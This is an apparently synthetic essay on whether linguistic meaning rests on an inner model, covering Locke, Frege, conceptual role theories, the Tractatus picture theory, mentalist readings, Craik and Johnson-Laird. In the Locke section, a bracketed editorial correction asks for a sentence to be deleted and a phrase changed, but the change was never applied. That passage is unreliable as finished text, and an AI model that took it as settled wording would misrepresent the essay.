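# Must meaning rest on an inner mechanism or model? The Tractatus, meaning as use, and connectionism

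## The question, and the distinctions it depends on

Philosophers of language ask what gives words their meaning and what it is to understand them. Some hold that a sentence has meaning because it models a possible situation, roughly as a map models a town, and many of them add that the model is in the speaker's mind. Others hold that meaning lies in what people do with words, or that it arises from the joint activity of many simple units such as nerve cells. On both of these views, meaning does not require a symbol-by-symbol model of the world.

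Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), a Viennese who taught at Cambridge, wrote a classic of each kind. In the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (German 1921, English 1922), he treated a sentence as a picture of a possible situation. He later rejected much of that book. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953, he held that a word's meaning is, in most cases, its use in the language.

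### One sentence, and some words for talking about it

Suppose Anna looks into the kitchen and says "the cat is on the mat". The sound she makes is a sign, a noise or mark that people use to mean something. Nothing in its acoustics ties it to cats, and a French speaker makes a different sound to say the same thing. A hearer who knows English grasps something that a hearer without English misses, and "meaning" is the ordinary name for whatever that is.

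Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for. When Anna says "the cat", the phrase refers to one particular animal. But reference cannot be the whole of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) shows this with an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose that the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys. Then "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" apply to the same creatures, yet John may believe that all animals with hearts have hearts while having no opinion about whether they have kidneys.

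The proposition is what the whole sentence says, namely that the cat is on the mat. Anna believes it, her brother may doubt it, the French speaker can express it too, and it is either true or false. (English translations of the *Tractatus* use "proposition" a little differently, for the sentence together with its relation to the world.) Last, a mental representation is a state inside a thinker that stands for something, correctly or incorrectly. If Anna mistook a folded jumper for the cat, then on this way of talking, something in her stood for a cat on the mat when there was none. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the usual term, "content", for what such a state represents.

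Any English speaker can say what Anna's sentence means, but it is much harder to say which facts about Anna, or about English speakers, make it mean that. These two questions are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She can write down a community's rules about forks, and she can also ask how any set of rules comes to govern a community. A complete list of the rules would not answer the second question. The dispute between model and use is mostly about the similar question of which facts give words their meaning.

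Wittgenstein wrote in the *Investigations* that "every sign by itself seems dead," and asked whether something breathes life into the sign when people use it, or whether the use is its life. Hopkins, in *Wittgenstein and the Life of Signs*, reads these as two rival accounts of meaning. In the first, the life comes from mental activity behind the words.

### Locke's ideas and Frege's objection

That first account is old, and it is probably the one most people would give if pressed. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, from the late seventeenth century, Locke argued that a man's thoughts are "within his own breast, invisible and hidden from others", so he needs words as outward marks to make them known. He thought the connection between sound and idea was arbitrary, since otherwise there would be only one language. A parrot can learn to produce the sounds but still has no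 language, because it does not use them as signs of anything it conceives.

Locke also argued that a speaker's words stand, immediately, for *his own* ideas and nothing else. Nobody can make a word the sign of something he has no idea of, he reasoned, because it would then be a sign of he knows not what, and so of nothing. In Locke's example, a child who has noticed only the shining yellow colour of gold means that colour by "gold", and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone else adds great weight to the idea, a third person adds that gold melts, and a fourth that it can be hammered into shape. According to Locke, each of them means by the word only the idea that he has put together.

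On Locke's account, if a child uses "gold" to mean only a yellow colour, then the child speaks truly in calling a peacock's tail gold, even though we want to say the child is wrong. Locke accepts that common use ties sounds to ideas by "a tacit consent", and that a person who departs from it does not speak properly. He remarks that even the emperor Augustus could not make a new Latin word. But he insists that a person's words, as that person uses them, signify only that person's own ideas, so common use determines whether someone speaks properly but not what they mean.

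Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who did most to found modern logic, thought this made communication unintelligible. Frege (1952), in *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege*, an English collection that includes his 1892 essay on sense and reference, distinguished ideas, which are private to one person, from thoughts, which are objective contents "capable of being the common property of several thinkers". A thought in this sense is close to what this section has called a proposition. *The Extremely Special Third Realm*, an online essay on Frege, quotes his example from geometry. If the content of the Pythagorean theorem were an idea in somebody's mind, we ought to speak of "my Pythagorean theorem" and "his Pythagorean theorem", and these would be different theorems.

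The trouble is clearest in disagreement. When Anna says "I'm hungry" and her brother replies "I'm not", they don't contradict each other, because each is talking about a different person. If words stood only for the speaker's own ideas, every apparent disagreement would be like this. If Anna and her brother argued about where the cat is, she would be describing her idea of the cat and he would be describing his, so they would not actually disagree.

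Locke had seen part of this. He noted that if speaker and hearer applied a sound to different ideas, they would "speak two languages", and that people mostly assume, without checking, that their ideas match. A follower of Locke might add that matching is enough, just as two separate copies of a novel contain the same story. This reply is probably better than it first looks.

[Correction to the text above: delete the last sentence, which slipped into the first person, and in the paragraph on Frege read "It is close to a proposition" for "It is close to what this section has called a proposition". The section continues from "they contain one story".]

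The reply has some force, because Frege's objection defeats the view that a meaning is a particular item in one person's mind but leaves open that different people have inner items of the same kind. Anyone who defends this possibility needs a standard for when two inner items count as the same kind, and nobody can apply that standard by looking inward.

Frege placed thoughts in a "third realm", neither physical nor mental, so he had to explain how anyone grasps them. Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, discusses Frege's remark that without a "non-sensible something" everyone would stay shut up in an inner world. On Wolfgang Malzkorn's reading, Frege excluded ideas from meaning but held that we grasp thoughts by means of them. Rousse answers that we grasp thoughts through language.

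### What meaning consists in, and what speakers need

A constitutive claim is about what meaning consists in, while a causal claim is about what makes a speaker able to mean things. The sentence "Anna's words mean what they do because of a representation in her head" can be read either way, and the two readings need different support.

A diner needs working fingers and a memory to hold her fork correctly, but nobody would examine her fingers to find out why that way of holding it is correct. Similarly, a philosopher can grant that speech requires an elaborate inner mechanism and still deny that meaning consists in the mechanism's states. The two claims have different consequences for two speakers who use every word alike, in all actual and possible circumstances, but whose brains work on different principles. The speakers may mean different things if meaning consists in the mechanism's states,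 but if the mechanism only makes speech possible, the difference between their brains need not affect what they mean.

Experiments on brains or artificial networks bear directly on the causal claim, but getting from there to the constitutive claim takes another premise. The usual argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that if psychology must posit inner representations to explain how people understand words, it is natural to suppose that words inherit their meanings from those representations. But a dictionary entry also represents what "mat" means, and it does not make the word mean that. A defender can answer that the inner representation is of mats, rather than of facts about the word "mat", and that the word gets its meaning from that content. We then have to ask what gives the inner representation its content.

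### Model or use, inside or outside

Whether meaning is a modelling relation is a separate question from whether it lies inside the head. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that combines oscillations so that its output rises and falls as the water does, though it looks nothing like a tide. This model is outside the head, but Craik hypothesised that brains contain models too.

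Use can also be internal to a thinker. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes theories on which the meaning of a representation is its role in a thinker's perception, reasoning and decisions. Combining the possible answers to the two questions gives four positions.

| | Outside the head | Inside the head |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning as modelling** | The *Tractatus*, on one reading: a sentence shares a structure with a possible situation | Fodor: thoughts are inner sentences whose parts stand for things. Craik: the brain carries a small-scale model of reality |
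| **Meaning as use** | The later Wittgenstein: use in the language. Brandom: a society's standards for correct speech | Conceptual role theories, as Block describes them: a thought's part in reasoning |

Some of these placements are rough. Hopkins would move the *Tractatus* to the right, because Wittgenstein told Bertrand Russell in a letter that a thought has "psychical constituents" corresponding to words. Jerry Fodor, the American philosopher most closely associated with the language of thought, shares a cell with Craik, although their inner items differ. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* is a mental word for whales that combines with a mental word for mammals to form a mental sentence, which is much more like a line of print than a tide predictor. Fodor's mental sentences count as "modelling" only in the broad sense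 that their parts stand for things and the arrangement of those parts determines what would make the whole true.

Among use theorists, Robert Brandom explains meaning by what a society treats as appropriate to say, while Paul Horwich appeals to regularities in what an individual speaker accepts. An individual's use of words may still consist entirely of outward behaviour, so Horwich's focus on the individual does not by itself make meaning something inner. Connectionism tries to explain mental abilities by networks of simple units whose connections change through learning. It starts as a causal account, and which view of what meaning consists in it favours is a matter for argument.

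### Conceptual role theories

Seeing the cat on the mat tends to make Anna think that the cat is on the mat. This thought leads her to conclude that an animal is on the mat, because she also believes that cats are animals, and to lift the cat if she wants to shake out the mat. According to a conceptual role theory, the thought gets its meaning from this pattern of causes and effects. Block includes the effects the thought would have had in other circumstances, but excludes effects that have nothing to do with meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts might have for the immune system.

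The theory works best for logical words. Someone who moves from "p" and "q" to "p and q", and from "p and q" back to "p", seems to grasp the whole meaning of "and". It also suits scientific terms. Students of Newton's mechanics learn "force" and "mass" together by solving problems, not from definitions in independent terms.

"Water" is a harder case. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet whose inhabitants have a liquid that seems just like water but is a different substance. A person there could match Anna in every inner role and still refer to something else by "water". Some theorists respond by splitting meaning into two factors, a role inside the person and a relation of reference to things outside. Harman, in *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, denies that conceptual role is purely internal. He includes relations to the world in it, so his view does not belong in the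 "inside the head" column.

Fodor and Ernie Lepore asked what holds the two factors together. For example, why couldn't a sentence have the inner role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number? Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth-conditions faces the same question. This is a fair objection to being singled out, but it doesn't answer the question.

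Fodor and Lepore also raised a difficulty that revives Frege's complaint about Locke. If every inference a person draws with "cat" contributes to its meaning, then Anna, who thinks cats are treacherous, means something different by the word than her brother, who does not, and they are talking past each other again. A theorist can count only some inferences as fixing meaning, but must then say which. Or she can settle for similar meanings instead of identical ones, which Block thinks may be all that psychology needs. Locke could have given much the same answer, and both he and the theorist would have to explain how similar two people's meanings must be for them to disagree about the same cat.

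## The Tractatus: a sentence as a model of a possible situation

For Anna and her brother to disagree about the cat, she must affirm something that he denies. Locke looked for it among their ideas. On the picture theory, it is a possible situation, a way things in the world could be arranged, whether or not they are arranged that way. The parts of the sentence stand for things, and the arrangement of the parts shows how the things would be arranged if the sentence were true.

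### Toys in a Paris courtroom

In the autumn of 1914 Wittgenstein, then on military service, read about a Paris court in which someone had represented a car accident with dolls. In his notebook entry for 29 September, published in *Tagebücher 1914-1916* (1969), he remarked that in a sentence we put a world together on a trial basis, then mentioned the court in a bracketed aside. He added that the nature of truth ought to follow from this at once, if he were not blind. According to Sterrett's *Pictures, Models, and Measures*, he later told the story to several friends. She has also found a sketch from a 1914 Paris magazine of a lawyer demonstrating a traffic accident with a model bus and dolls.

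Sterrett holds that Wittgenstein began to call sentences pictures on that September day. This may be slightly too simple, since he had already written on 20 September that a sentence is a logical *Abbild*, a likeness, of its meaning, and he repeated the thought a week later. The courtroom example seems to have shown him how such a likeness works, and above all how it can be false.

Suppose a lawyer puts three toys on a table. A red toy car stands for a taxi, a blue one for a doctor's car, and a doll for a baker who was crossing the road. She pushes the red car against the back of the blue car and stands the doll in front of the blue one.

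The toys function as names. The model's structure is the way they are arranged, with the red toy touching the back of the blue one and the doll in front. Its sense is the situation it represents, in which the taxi is touching the back of the doctor's car and the baker is in front. The model is false if the taxi stopped a metre short, or if the baker was still on the pavement. We can find out whether it is true only by comparing it with the street.

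False sentences were hard to explain. "A picture can represent relations that do not exist!!!" Wittgenstein wrote (in German) on 30 September, and he asked how this was possible. If a sentence stood for a fact as a name stands for its bearer, a false sentence would stand for nothing and ought to be meaningless. The toys suggest an answer. The taxi, the doctor's car and the baker all exist, so each toy stands for something whether or not there was a collision. If the model is false, only the matching arrangement in the street is missing, and the arrangement of toys on the table can still represent it.

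A name on its own is neither true nor false. Someone who puts the doll on an empty table and says "that's the baker" has not yet made any claim about the accident. Neither has someone who only lists "taxi, car, baker".

### Objects, structure and form

*Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (Wittgenstein, 1922), a book of short numbered remarks, starts with the world and turns to language later. The world consists of facts, and the most basic facts are states of affairs that obtain ("atomic facts" in the 1922 translation). A state of affairs is a combination of objects, which hang in one another like the links of a chain, with nothing else holding them together. To know an object is to know every way it could combine with others. A speck in the visual field need not be red, for example, but it must have some colour, and a musical tone must have some pitch.

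He adds two much stronger claims. The first is that states of affairs are independent, so we can infer nothing about any other from the existence of one. The second is that objects are simple, meaning that they have no parts. Taxis and bakers do have parts, so the toy model is only a stand-in for the case he had in mind.

Wittgenstein calls a picture "a model of reality" (*Modell* in the German) at remark 2.12. He compares the correlations between its elements and things to feelers with which the picture touches reality. A picture's structure is the way its elements are actually combined, and its form is the possibility of their being combined in that way. Toy cars, like real cars, can touch, stand apart or face each other. Because they share these possibilities, the lawyer can use the toys to represent any position of the real cars, including positions the cars were never in.

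A spatial model shares spatial form with what it depicts, and a coloured picture shares colour. But Wittgenstein thinks that every picture must share at least logical form with reality. Roughly, its elements must be able to combine in the same ways as the things they stand for. A picture cannot depict this shared form, though anyone who can read the picture can see it there.

A printed sentence doesn't look like a picture. To show what the two have in common, Wittgenstein asks us to imagine a sentence made of tables, chairs and books instead of written signs, with their positions expressing what it says. The lawyer's toys are a sentence of that kind. Likewise, in "the taxi touched the doctor's car", the *fact* that one name stands to the left of "touched" and the other to the right says that the taxi touched the car. If the names switch places, the words are the same, but the sentence says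 that the doctor's car touched the taxi.

The lawyer has no toy that stands for touching; she shows it by making the toys touch. Commentators disagree about whether such a relation is itself one of the objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Logical Atomism* (2004) reports that Irving Copi and Elizabeth Anscombe took objects to be particular things only, while Erik Stenius and the Hintikkas included properties and relations. Wittgenstein said in 1930–31 that objects include relations. When he wrote the book, he may have had no firm view and may have expected analysis to settle the question.

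### Hertz's models and the gramophone record

According to remark 4.04, a sentence must have exactly as many distinguishable parts as the situation it represents. Wittgenstein refers there to the dynamical models in the *Mechanics* of the physicist Heinrich Hertz. Hertz held that we form pictures of external objects so that what follows from a picture in thought is a picture of what follows in nature. Nordmann (2002) points out in *Another New Wittgenstein* that Hertz also insisted that we cannot know whether a model and its original agree in anything except that one is a model of the other.

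Hertz's models are therefore very different from an engineer's scale models, which have to resemble the real thing physically and can behave differently when their size changes. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann noted that a small flying machine may support its own weight while a larger copy cannot, because weight grows with the cube of the length and surface only with the square. Sterrett thinks that experimental models of this sort, which Wittgenstein would have met as a student of aeronautics, lie behind the picture theory. Nordmann thinks Hertz is the better guide, and the courtroom example supports him. The lawyer's toys weigh almost nothing and would never crumple, but this doesn't affect what her model represents. A sentence can likewise represent a collision without behaving like a car.

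A sentence can represent something without resembling it because a rule connects the two. Wittgenstein's best illustration comes from music. The sound of a symphony, the written score and the groove of a gramophone record have no obvious resemblance, but a musician can get the symphony from the score by a general rule. By another rule, one could recover the symphony from the groove and then write out the score again. Wittgenstein says that their inner similarity *consists* in there being such rules. He calls the rule a law of projection, a term from geometry.

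For example, when a melody rises, the notes climb the stave, the wiggles in the record's groove get closer together, and the vibrations in the air get faster. The score and the record look like dots and scratches to someone who doesn't know the rules connecting them, but the rules let us work out each of the three from the others, or at least, as Raleigh adds in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, a close approximation. The qualification is needed because a score leaves a good deal to the players. Guter objects that the comparison leaves out what is musical about music. That is a fair criticism of it as an account of music, but here it only has to show that two things can share a structure without looking alike.

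The courtroom model also needs a method of projection. The lawyer has told the court which toy stands for which thing, but she also relies on positions on the table standing for positions in the street. Another lawyer might use the same three toys, in the same places, to show the order in which the taxi, the doctor and the baker arrived. The names and their arrangement would be unchanged, but the model would represent a different situation.

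This bears on a dispute about how seriously to take the geometrical idea of projection. Anscombe liked the word "projection" because, given a projection and its method, you can tell what is projected even if it does not exist, as a false sentence requires. Nordmann replies that correlating names with things is enough to explain this. The example of the two lawyers suggests that relations must be correlated too, and Wittgenstein had noted on 25 September 1914 that this must happen "in some way".

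Wittgenstein does not really explain how a sentence is projected onto a possible situation. He writes at remark 3.11 that the method of projection is the thinking of the sense of the proposition. Scholars dispute whether that makes thoughts prior to sentences. Either way, the method is not a rule that one could write down and check, unlike the rule for reading a musical score.

### Building complex sentences

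The lawyer can't show everything with the toys on her table. She can show the taxi touching the doctor's car, but not merely that the two didn't touch. If she moves the toys apart, she puts the taxi somewhere in particular, which is more than she meant to say. And if she knows that either the taxi touched the car or the baker was in front of it, but not which, no arrangement of the toys will show that.

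The solution in the *Tractatus* is to build such sentences out of simpler ones. An elementary proposition consists only of names and asserts that a single state of affairs exists. Every other proposition is a truth-function of elementary propositions, which means that its truth or falsity depends only on theirs. Let *p* be "the taxi was touching the doctor's car" and *q* be "the baker was in front of the doctor's car", and pretend that both are elementary. Since each can be true or false whatever the other is, there are four possibilities:

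| *p* | *q* | neither *p* nor *q* | *p* or *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true |
| true | false | false | true |
| false | false | true | false |

A proposition built from *p* and *q* agrees or disagrees with each of the four rows of the truth table, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible columns, and Wittgenstein lists them all. In general, *n* elementary propositions have 2ⁿ possible combinations of truth and falsity, and so 2 to the power 2ⁿ truth-functions, which makes 256 for three propositions.

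The column is the whole meaning of the compound. To understand "*p* or *q*" is to know that it rules out the last row and leaves the other three open. One of the sixteen columns is true in every row and belongs to a tautology, such as "the taxi was touching the car or it wasn't". This gives no information about the accident because it rules nothing out. The column that is false in every row belongs to a contradiction. Wittgenstein accepts that tautologies and contradictions are part of the symbolism but are not pictures, which is in tension with his general statement that propositions are pictures of reality. The picture theory fits elementary propositions best. For other propositions, the explanation of meaning rests mainly on which possibilities they allow and which they rule out.

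He needs only one operation to build them, the one in the third column, which denies everything it is applied to. "Not *p*" is "neither *p* nor *p*". Applying the operation to *p* and *q* gives "neither *p* nor *q*", and applying it again to that result gives "*p* or *q*", because it swaps "true" and "false" throughout the third column.

Wittgenstein's "fundamental thought" is that words such as "not" and "or" don't stand for anything. The lawyer could deny the collision by setting it up with the toys and shaking her head, and the shake would not be a fourth toy. The lack of a toy for "not" doesn't settle the matter, though, since there was no toy for touching either. Wittgenstein's argument relies on double negation. "It is not the case that the taxi did not touch the car" means the same as "the taxi touched the car". If "not" named an object, only the first sentence would be about that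 object, so the two sentences would have to mean different things.

If what a sentence says is a matter of which possibilities it allows, it is hard to maintain that the two sentences say different things when they can never differ in truth. Within the picture theory, then, the argument looks good to critics as well as supporters. Simons, in *Winnowing Wittgenstein*, rejects much of the *Tractatus* but keeps the claim that logical words do not represent.

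The word "all" is more troublesome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the *Tractatus* treats "everything is G" as the long conjunction "*a* is G, and *b* is G, and so on" through all the objects. If the list covered the people in a room, one would have to add that nobody else was there. Wittgenstein thought that no such addition was needed, or even possible, for simple objects. By 1932 he had decided this was a mistake. If there are infinitely many objects, "and so on" does not abbreviate a list that somebody could in principle finish.

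### The argument for simple objects

The Tractatus argues in remarks 2.0211 and 2.0212 that there must be objects without parts. If the world had no "substance", meaning no simple objects, then a proposition could have sense only if some other proposition were true, so we could not make any picture of the world, true or false.

It helps to see first what Wittgenstein does with a complex thing like the taxi. A statement about a complex, he holds, can be analysed into statements about its parts together with a statement that the parts are combined in the right way. Suppose for simplicity that the taxi is a body bolted to a chassis. "The taxi is in Paris" then becomes "the body is in Paris, the chassis is in Paris, and the body is bolted to the chassis". If nobody ever bolted them together, the sentence is simply false. It doesn't become meaningless for want of a taxi. (The recipe is rough.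 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it fails for exact weights: a taxi that weighs a tonne does not have a body that weighs a tonne and a chassis that weighs a tonne.)

But the body and the chassis are complex too, so the analysis has to go on. Suppose that it never reaches anything simple, and that everything that exists might not have existed. Then, on the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the names in even a fully analysed sentence would stand for things that might not have existed. In a possible situation where one of those things is missing, the sentence would be neither true nor false. Whether it had a truth-value would depend on whether another sentence was true, the one saying that the parts of the missing thing are put together. But a sentence with a definite sense must be true or false in *every* possible situation. So no sentence would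 have a definite sense, which for Wittgenstein means that no sentence would have any sense at all. Since we do say things with sense, some things must exist in every possible situation. These things can't have parts, because anything with parts could fail to exist if its parts were separated.

The argument is ingenious, but it relies on assumptions that a reader can reasonably reject. One is that a name has nothing to stand for when we describe a situation in which its bearer does not exist. In "if the taxi had never been built, it would not have hit anyone", we use "the taxi" to talk about the actual taxi, and what we say about the imagined situation seems true. If so, "the taxi touched the doctor's car" is false in that situation, and the problem does not arise.

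The Tractatus also requires a sentence with sense to be true or false in every possible situation. "The baker was near the car" has no definite truth-value when the baker is at certain middling distances, yet the court understands it well. This problem worried Wittgenstein at the time. Nordmann quotes notebook entries from June 1915 about whether "the book is lying on the table" has a completely clear sense, since there could easily be cases where one would not know what to say. Wittgenstein answered that what we *mean* must always be sharp. The argument for simples depends on this claim, which he held more as a conviction than as something he had shown.

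Wittgenstein never gave an example of a simple object. In 1915 he thought the smallest visible patches in the visual field might qualify. Much later, when his friend Norman Malcolm asked him for an example, he said that he had regarded himself as a logician, and that it was not a logician's business to decide which things were simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that he never gave an adequate way to tell when an analysis is complete. After the Tractatus, he gave up the claim that elementary propositions are independent of one another, because of a problem about colours, and went on to attack the idea of absolute simples.

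The picture theory can probably work without simple objects. The lawyer's model works even though taxis have parts, because the court can take it for granted that there was a taxi. Simons recommends a similar approach for the theory as a whole, keeping elementary sentences but dropping simple objects.

### Understanding a new sentence

If the lawyer rearranges the toys so that the red car is on its side with the doll on top of it, nobody needs to explain the new arrangement. Anyone who knows which toy stands for what, and that the toys' positions stand for the positions of the real things, can see at once what the lawyer is now claiming, however unlikely it is.

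In the *Tractatus*, Wittgenstein writes that to understand a proposition is "to know what is the case, if it is true" (4.024). We can know this without knowing whether it *is* true, as jurors do before they hear the evidence. We get this knowledge from the parts of the sentence and the way they are combined. People have to explain to us what the words mean, but we can then understand new sentences without further explanation. Hardly anyone will have met "the baker hid the taxi under a haystack" before, but any English speaker can easily understand it.

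In October 1914 Wittgenstein considered a code in which "Kilo" means "I am well". This seems to be a counterexample to the picture theory, because a single sign with no parts seems to be true or false. He replied that one can assign a simple sign to the sense of a sentence, but the thought it conveys must still have parts. Whether or not that reply succeeds, speakers of a language made up entirely of such code words would have to learn every message separately, and could communicate only those messages for which they had already agreed on a word. The contrast with ordinary language is the best evidence for the picture theory, although strictly it supports only the claim that the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts and their arrangement. Someone who rejects pictures and explains the parts in some other way can accept that claim too.

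Wittgenstein says less about how anyone comes to understand the parts. He says we can explain a simple name by using it in propositions, but people can understand those propositions only if they already know what the name means. He does not say how a learner could start. With the toys, the lawyer can point at the doll and tell the court in ordinary French whom it stands for, but a child learning a first language has no other language in which to receive such an explanation.

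If the real names in our sentences stand for simple objects, then nobody has ever been able to say what the parts of "the taxi touched the car" ultimately are, even though everyone understands it. Wittgenstein was aware of this. He remarks that people can speak without any idea how each word has its meaning, just as they speak without knowing how they produce the individual sounds, and that the "silent adjustments" everyday language demands are enormously complicated. He did not try to say what makes those adjustments, and Raleigh suggests that he thought such questions belonged to psychology.

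## The case for a model in the mind: Tractarian thoughts, the language of thought and mental models

Several readers of the *Tractatus* think Wittgenstein did have an idea of what lies behind the silent adjustments. On their reading, "the taxi touched the doctor's car" has a sense because the speaker has a thought with that sense, and the thought is itself a picture, with mental parts in place of toys. Other readers think the picture theory needs no inner picture. Their main objection to one also applies to some modern theories of a model in the mind.

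### Does the *Tractatus* need a mental mechanism?

The mentalist readers start from remark 3.11, where Wittgenstein says that the method of projection is to think the sense of the proposition. If marks on paper represent nothing until somebody thinks their sense, then thinking seems to come before language. At 4.002 Wittgenstein also says that language disguises thought, as clothes can hide the shape of a body, which suggests that there is a thought beneath the language.

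Wittgenstein's letter to Russell is the most direct evidence. *Unpublished correspondence between Russell & Wittgenstein* (McGuinness and von Wright, 1990) prints the queries Russell sent on 13 August 1919, after reading the *Tractatus* in manuscript. One was "Does a Gedanke [thought] consist of words?" Wittgenstein replied that it did not, but that it consisted of "psychical constituents that have the same sort of relation to reality as words". He didn't know what these constituents were and left the question to psychology.

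Other remarks point the opposite way. Wittgenstein writes at 3.5 that the propositional sign, applied and thought, *is* the thought, and at 4 that a thought is a proposition with a sense. These remarks seem to treat the thought and the proposition as the same thing. He writes at 3.262 that the application of signs shows what the signs fail to express. At 4.1121 he says that psychology is no closer to philosophy than any other natural science, and complains that philosophers who studied thought processes mostly got entangled in inessential psychology.

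Norman Malcolm gave the plainest mentalist reading. *Against the Psychologistic Reading of the Tractatus 3.11*, by Nomura, reports that Malcolm's *Nothing Is Hidden* attributed to Wittgenstein the view that a mental element means an object by its own nature, and that a name comes to mean the object because convention ties the name to the mental element. On this view, when the lawyer says that the taxi touched the car, the situation in the street, her thought and her sentence have matching structures. Moisl, in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, finds this arrangement in Boethius, who held around the year 500 that spoken words signify concepts by convention and that concepts signify things without it.

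Malcolm also used the inner structure to explain how a vague sentence can have the sharp sense that Wittgenstein required. Since nobody who says "the baker was near the car" is aware of analysing it into elementary propositions, Malcolm concluded that the analysis must be largely unconscious. He compared this view to the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory that rapid mental processes, hidden from introspection, connect abstract structures to the words we speak.

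Donna Summerfield had a different reason for looking inside the speaker. People can interpret any ordinary sign in several ways. If the court asks how to read the toys, the lawyer can hand round a diagram, but then somebody may ask how to read the diagram. If every explanation is another sign, the explaining never ends. Summerfield therefore argued in 1992 that Wittgenstein assumed a language of thought, whose sentences need no interpretation because their form shows exactly what they say. She thought that mental items represent situations by being logical pictures of them, whereas Malcolm thought that they mean things by their own nature.

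Aalto-Heinilä (2001), in *Thoughts of the Tractatus*, replies that an inner copy would explain nothing. According to the letter to Russell, the parts of a thought are related to reality just as words are, so if we are puzzled about how words stand for things, we should be equally puzzled about how the parts of a thought do. She borrows a comparison from the *Investigations*, in which someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Similarly, suppose the lawyer has a second set of toys in her briefcase, arranged exactly like the set on the table. If the court doesn't know how the toys on the table correspond to the street, opening the briefcase won't help.

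This seems to me a decisive objection to Malcolm's matching structures.

Summerfield's theory is less exposed to it, because her inner sentences are clearer than the spoken ones rather than mere copies. Aalto-Heinilä answers that a fully analysed sentence still belongs to the same language as the unanalysed one, so no translation into an inner language takes place. Summerfield also agrees that thoughts represent through their logical features and not through being mental, so an equally clear sentence on paper would do just as well. How people use an ambiguous sign usually shows what it means. "Bank" has two meanings, but hardly anyone who hears it in a conversation about mortgages thinks of a river.

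Nomura tries to remove the mentalists' best evidence by rereading 3.11. In an early version of the book, Wittgenstein identified the method of projection with the manner of applying the propositional sign, and applying the sign with thinking its sense. Nomura takes "thinking" here to cover any use of a sentence, aloud or silent, as when a diner tells herself that she had meat last night and will have fish today. This reading fits remark 3.5 well but fits the letter to Russell less well, because Wittgenstein wrote there that thoughts do not consist of words, and silent speech does seem to. The early version is not conclusive either, since a mentalist could use the same identity to explain applying a sign in terms of thinking.

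Silva (2018), in *Pensamento e mentalismos no Tractatus de Wittgenstein*, finds serious difficulties in both mentalist and anti-mentalist readings of the Tractatus. Cora Diamond holds that the philosopher Peter Winch was right to reject mentalist readings, but that his own reading has problems too. Most likely, Wittgenstein believed in mental constituents but gave them no role in the picture theory. Anyone who wants to show that meaning needs a model in the mind will therefore need arguments from outside the Tractatus.

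### Craik's working models

People can learn something new from a model with moving parts, whereas a second copy of the same newspaper is useless because it only repeats the first. Kelvin's tide predictor can run faster than the real tides, so a harbour master can use it today to read off next Tuesday's high water.

Craik thought that reasoning works in the same way, in three stages. A person translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols by inference, and translates these back into outside events. He compared this to the "predictor" of an anti-aircraft gun. The operators set its gears to represent an aeroplane's movement, the gears turn, and their new positions show where the aeroplane will be. The mechanism is useful because it is cheaper, quicker or more convenient to run than the process it imitates.

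Craik reasoned that if the brain contains a small-scale model of the world and of the body's possible actions, an organism can try out several actions and choose the best before it moves. Suppose that Anna is carrying a pan of soup and finds the cat asleep in the doorway. She can imagine stepping over it, foresee that the cat would wake halfway and make her spill the soup, and go round by the hall instead. The inner model would be useful because Anna learns from it what would happen without having to try it.

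However, Craik argued mainly by analogy. Machines can predict by modelling, but it doesn't follow that people predict that way. Someone who judges that a pile of plates will fall may be simulating the pile in their mind, or may just have noticed that it leans. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers on intuitive physics still have no strong consensus on which kind of explanation is correct. Even if Craik were completely right, a theory of how Anna foresees the cat's movements would not yet explain what "cat" means.

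### Johnson-Laird's mental models

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird extended the idea to how people understand sentences. According to *What are mental models?*, Craik had thought that people reason by verbal rules, and cognitive scientists generally assumed that people follow the laws of logic until Johnson-Laird published *Mental Models* in 1983. In his theory, someone who understands a description builds a model with the same structure as the situation, much like an architect's model of a building. *What are mental models?* compares these models to the pictures of the *Tractatus*.

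For example, suppose that Anna's brother asks her over the telephone about the kitchen table, and she tells him:

- The cup is to the right of the plate.
- The spoon is to the left of the plate.
- The salt is in front of the spoon.
- The jug is in front of the cup.

He wants to know where the salt is in relation to the jug. On Johnson-Laird's theory, he builds up an arrangement as he listens:

| | | |
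|---|---|---|
| spoon | plate | cup |
| salt | | jug |

He can now see that the salt is to the left of the jug, although Anna never said so. Before he relies on this, he should check whether any arrangement that fits what she told him puts the salt anywhere else in relation to the jug. None does, so the conclusion follows.

Someone who reasons by formal rules would reach the same conclusion, but would need one rule to turn "the cup is to the right of the plate" into "the plate is to the left of the cup", and another to infer that the spoon is to the left of the cup. The two theories differ on which problems should be hard. Suppose Anna says instead that the plate is to the right of the cup, the spoon is to the left of the plate, the salt is in front of the spoon and the jug is in front of the plate. This should be easier with rules, because she has stated that the spoon is to the left of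 the plate, and her brother can ignore the cup. It should be harder with models, because the cup may be on either side of the spoon, and he has to consider both arrangements, although the salt is to the left of the jug in each.

In 1989, Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird found in experiments that people did better on problems like these when the description fitted only one arrangement. This is good evidence for models, though a defender of rules can answer that the ambiguous description also contains an irrelevant remark about the cup, which may distract people.

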